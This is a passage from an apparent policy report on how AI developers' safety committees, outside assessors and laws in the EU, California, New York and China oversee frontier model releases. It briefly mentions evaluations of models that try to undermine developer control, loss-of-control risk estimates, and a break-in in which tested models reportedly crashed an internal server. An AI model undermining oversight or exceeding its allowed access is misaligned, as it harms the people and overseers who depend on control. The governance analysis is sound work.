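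California's agreement also promises the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. This could be much stronger than the power to halt a release, which only works if the committee learns of a problem and acts. If every major release needs the committee's approval, a model can't go out until the committee has considered it. OpenAI and its nonprofit had to put the right into a contract and send it to the attorney general. But Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed the restructuring, points out that OpenAI hasn't disclosed the wording or explained what it counts as "safety and security".

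### How the committee has used its powers

The best evidence comes from Kolter's testimony at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, quoted by Not For Private Gain. He said that on two occasions "we sort of formally requested a delay of models". On many other occasions, the committee asked for more information before its final review, which also delayed the model. Kolter said nobody had pushed back.

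Kolter's quoted testimony is stronger evidence of restraint than anything OpenAI has published about the Safety Advisory Group, because it describes models being delayed, not just rated cautiously. But it doesn't identify the models, the length of the delays or what changed in the meantime. It's also unclear whether the advisory group had already raised the same concerns, which would mean the two bodies were working together as intended, or had recommended release, which would mean the directors found a problem that the staff reviewers had missed or thought acceptable.

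The Hugging Face break-in is a harder test because it didn't involve a release. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI staff linked suspicious activity to a test on 27 June 2026 but advised that they didn't need to stop it. The models crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its hacking tests three days later. Nobody outside the company knows whether the committee heard about any of this before the attack. OpenAI has since assigned the committee to oversee the investigation.

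The coalition's main complaint is that the committee lacks resources. Its members are part-time directors, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. OpenAI agreed to give the nonprofit the people and technology it reasonably needs, so the committee could presumably ask for these. Without staff, a director who doubts a safety report has to take those doubts to the people who wrote it.

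The committee gained expertise in September 2026, when Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, joined it. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, and wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, wasn't on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. A member who says this publicly on joining is unlikely to approve releases just to avoid disagreement. His appointment may also meet OpenAI's commitment to find, within a year, a second director who, like Kolter, sits only on the nonprofit's board. The OpenAI Foundation announced Christiano as a member of that board.

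The role of OpenAI's Mission Advisory Council is much less clear. The three dismissed safety researchers addressed their October letter to it as well as to the Safety and Security Committee, which suggests that they thought it had some responsibility for safety. Its name suggests that it advises on OpenAI's mission. But neither the agreements with the attorneys general nor the Frontier Governance Framework mentions it, so they give it no power to stop a release or demand documents. It has a similar name to the Mission & Strategy Committee, a committee of the nonprofit's directors whose members must be available to meet California's attorney general twice a year.

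No other developer has publicly described a board committee with comparable powers over individual releases. Alphabet directors sit on Google's AGI Futures Council, but it only makes recommendations. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review of a Risk Report, and it has had good reason to do so. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic changed its threshold for novel weapons from models that can "significantly help" an attacker to models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. It then reported that its models didn't meet the new threshold. The change may be sensible, but an independent reviewer could have checked whether it was.

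### What the law requires

Western laws on frontier AI mostly require developers to assign responsibility for severe risks and publish how they have done it, whereas China requires them to have a committee.

| Rules | Status in December 2026 | Is an internal committee compulsory? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Voluntary, but a recognised way to comply with the AI Act | No, though appointing one is the easiest way to satisfy part of the code |
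| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | No |
| China's science and technology ethics review measures | In force since December 2023 | Yes, for AI research in ethically sensitive areas |

**The EU Code of Practice** is the most detailed of the three Western texts. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to defining who is responsible for systemic risk at every level of the organisation. Systemic risks are roughly the large-scale harms that safety frameworks cover. The code divides the work into four jobs: overseeing how the company handles the risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring the managers, and giving assurance that the whole arrangement works. Each job needs enough staff, money, information and computing power.

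A company can meet this commitment in its own way, but the code describes an arrangement that regulators will presume to be adequate. In it, a committee of the supervisory board or an independent council provides oversight. Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their work creates. A different executive, such as a chief risk officer, monitors those risks and must not also run research or product development. An internal auditor or someone in a similar role provides assurance. This arrangement closely resembles the three lines model.

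The committee in that arrangement sits above management, so a group of employees like the Safety Advisory Group wouldn't qualify. For EU purposes, OpenAI gives oversight to the directors of its Irish company. The monitoring rule could be awkward for Anthropic because the presumed arrangement bars anyone who runs research from the monitoring job, and Jared Kaplan was Anthropic's chief science officer when he became Responsible Scaling Officer. Anthropic could give the monitoring job to someone else or show that its own arrangement is just as good.

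The code also says companies should let staff challenge decisions about systemic risk and shouldn't retaliate against workers who take concerns to the authorities. Meta refused to sign it, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Companies that don't sign still have to comply with the AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce against developers of general-purpose models since August 2026.

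**California's SB 53** applies most fully to developers that build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework that describes, among other things, the "internal governance practices" that ensure they follow it. The framework must also describe how they review risk assessments and safeguards when deciding whether to deploy a model or use it extensively inside the company. A single officer, a committee or a meeting of executives could all satisfy these requirements, but a company that doesn't follow the arrangement it described can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

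Which document a promise appears in therefore matters. Not For Private Gain objects that OpenAI wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet SB 53 but left the Safety Advisory Group's main duties in the older Preparedness Framework. If only the newer document is enforceable, OpenAI could bypass the group without breaking California law. But the newer document refers readers to Appendix B of the older one, so a court might treat that appendix as part of the newer framework. SB 53 also forbids materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk, wherever they appear.

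SB 53's whistleblower rules may help committee members more than its governance rules do. They protect employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents, which fits members of a safety committee well. These employees can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who reports through it, and inform officers and directors about the reports at least once a quarter.

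Amendments brought **New York's RAISE Act** much closer to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a framework that covers their internal governance and report safety incidents within 72 hours. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Unlike California's law, the act has no special protections for whistleblowers.

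**China's ethics review measures** came from the Ministry of Science and Technology and nine other government bodies. They cover universities, hospitals and research institutes as well as companies. An organisation that works on AI must set up an ethics review committee if its research touches on sensitive ethical questions. The rules prescribe much of what Western companies decide for themselves:

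- The committee needs at least seven members, who can serve renewable terms of up to five years.
- They must include people with relevant technical knowledge, people with a background in ethics or law, both men and women, and someone from outside the organisation.
- At least five members must attend a review meeting, and a decision needs the support of two-thirds of those present.
- The committee can approve a project, require changes or refuse. Researchers may appeal, but to the same committee.

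Some projects also need a second review by outside experts. These include AI systems able to mobilise public opinion and highly autonomous decision systems that could endanger people's safety or health. In August 2025 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology proposed rules specifically for AI that take the same approach. The proposed rules would also allow local authorities to set up centres that review projects for other organisations.

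On paper, a Chinese ethics committee has more power than OpenAI's advisory group, because researchers can't lawfully start a covered project without the committee's approval. But the company chooses the members, and the review is designed for research projects rather than model releases. A committee that approved a training project in January might know little about what the model could do by June. The rules provide for follow-up reviews, normally at least once a year, but a developer may release several models between reviews.

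### Assessors inside the company

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. Anthropic also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR began in October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks in Anthropic's offices, company equipment and access to internal tools. METR publishes its conclusions, but Anthropic can require it to remove confidential information.

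METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and describe which findings depended on the missing evidence, so readers knew roughly how much they had to take on trust.

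OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ, but all are narrower than METR's terms at Anthropic.

Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, has six weeks to judge how well OpenAI's tests detect deception and similar behaviour. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff can use several models, including at least one that OpenAI hasn't released, and read the models' unedited reasoning. They can also see selected tests, transcripts and safety case documentation. OpenAI decides on requests for anything more, though Transluce will report what it asked for and what it got. Transluce can't publish results about models available only inside OpenAI.

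Apollo Research has more time and a broader task. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes sending six people to OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine their developers' control. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), include an unusual restriction. Apollo can publish information from a conversation with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell the public that it refused.

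METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, choosing its own priorities within that subject. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's work looks more like contract work than assessment, and that the programme is welcome but falls short of what Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports similar criticism from Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale. She objected that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that there were no standards yet for such programmes and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

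None of the published terms guarantee outside assessors access to a safety committee's papers. Transluce can read safety case documentation, so it may see some of the same evidence as the Safety Advisory Group, but it may not see the group's conclusions. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's, so it may not even share employees' right to a summary of the group's recommendation. METR is more likely to see such papers at Anthropic, where many employees can read the unredacted Risk Report, but it's unclear whether METR also sees the internal criticism of the draft.

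Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if their findings "carry little weight" in decisions. At OpenAI, the clearest route to a decision-maker is through the board. Transluce will send its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee and can take disputes there directly. This gives the directors a source of information that doesn't depend on management, which a committee without its own staff needs.

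### If leadership overrules the committee

Suppose the Safety Advisory Group asks for another month of work on the safeguards for a model rated High, but the chief executive schedules the release for the following week.

| Who could intervene | How they might find out | When | What they could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and Security Committee | A briefing from leadership, or a warning from staff | Before Tuesday, if someone tells them | Demand safeguards, or delay or halt the release |
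| California's attorney general | A whistleblower, or a regular meeting with OpenAI | Probably after Tuesday | Seek penalties under SB 53, or go to court over the 2025 agreement |
| European Commission | OpenAI's report on the model | Around the time of release | Demand information, require OpenAI to restrict or withdraw the model in the EU, and impose fines |
| Outside assessors | Documents or conversations within their remit | Before Tuesday only by luck | Alert the Safety and Security Committee, and publish later |

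Only the Safety and Security Committee is well placed to act before Tuesday. Its members should be briefed if this counts as a major release, and Kolter also receives any safety information that goes to the company's board. But the Preparedness Framework doesn't require leadership to tell the committee that it has rejected the group's advice, so a briefing could describe the tests and safeguards accurately and leave out the disagreement. If the committee's approval right covers the release, its members can at least ask what the group recommended.

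The attorney general would have a weaker case than it might seem. OpenAI's rules expressly allow overruling the group. Releasing a High model without sufficient safeguards would breach the Preparedness Framework, but the chief executive has decided that the safeguards are sufficient, and the state would have to show that this decision was wrong or that OpenAI misled the public about it. A member of the group could still report the danger, with legal protection. Four days is very little time for the attorney general's office to understand the evidence and persuade a judge.

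European officials might learn more than the public does. Under the Code of Practice, a company's report on a new model has to explain why the risks are acceptable and how the company decided to go ahead. If the company's own reviewers had advised against release, it would be hard to give an honest account of the decision without saying so. But the report normally arrives by the time the model goes on the market, so officials would probably read it while people were already using the model.

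An assessor might hear about the dispute from a researcher over lunch. At OpenAI, Apollo couldn't publish that on the researcher's word alone. NPR reports that if the researcher wasn't on the list of approved contacts, Apollo would have to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Transluce could take a concern directly to the Safety and Security Committee, but Transluce's assignment wouldn't cover a disagreement about biological safeguards.

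OpenAI could make the strongest of these checks much more reliable by adding one rule for releases. Whenever leadership rejects the advisory group's recommendation, the group's chair would send the recommendation and any dissenting views to the Safety and Security Committee, and the release would wait until the committee replied. The chief executive would still make the first decision, and an emergency withdrawal of a model wouldn't have to wait. The rule would delay releases by a few days in what should be rare cases, but the directors would no longer have to find out about the disagreement by chance.
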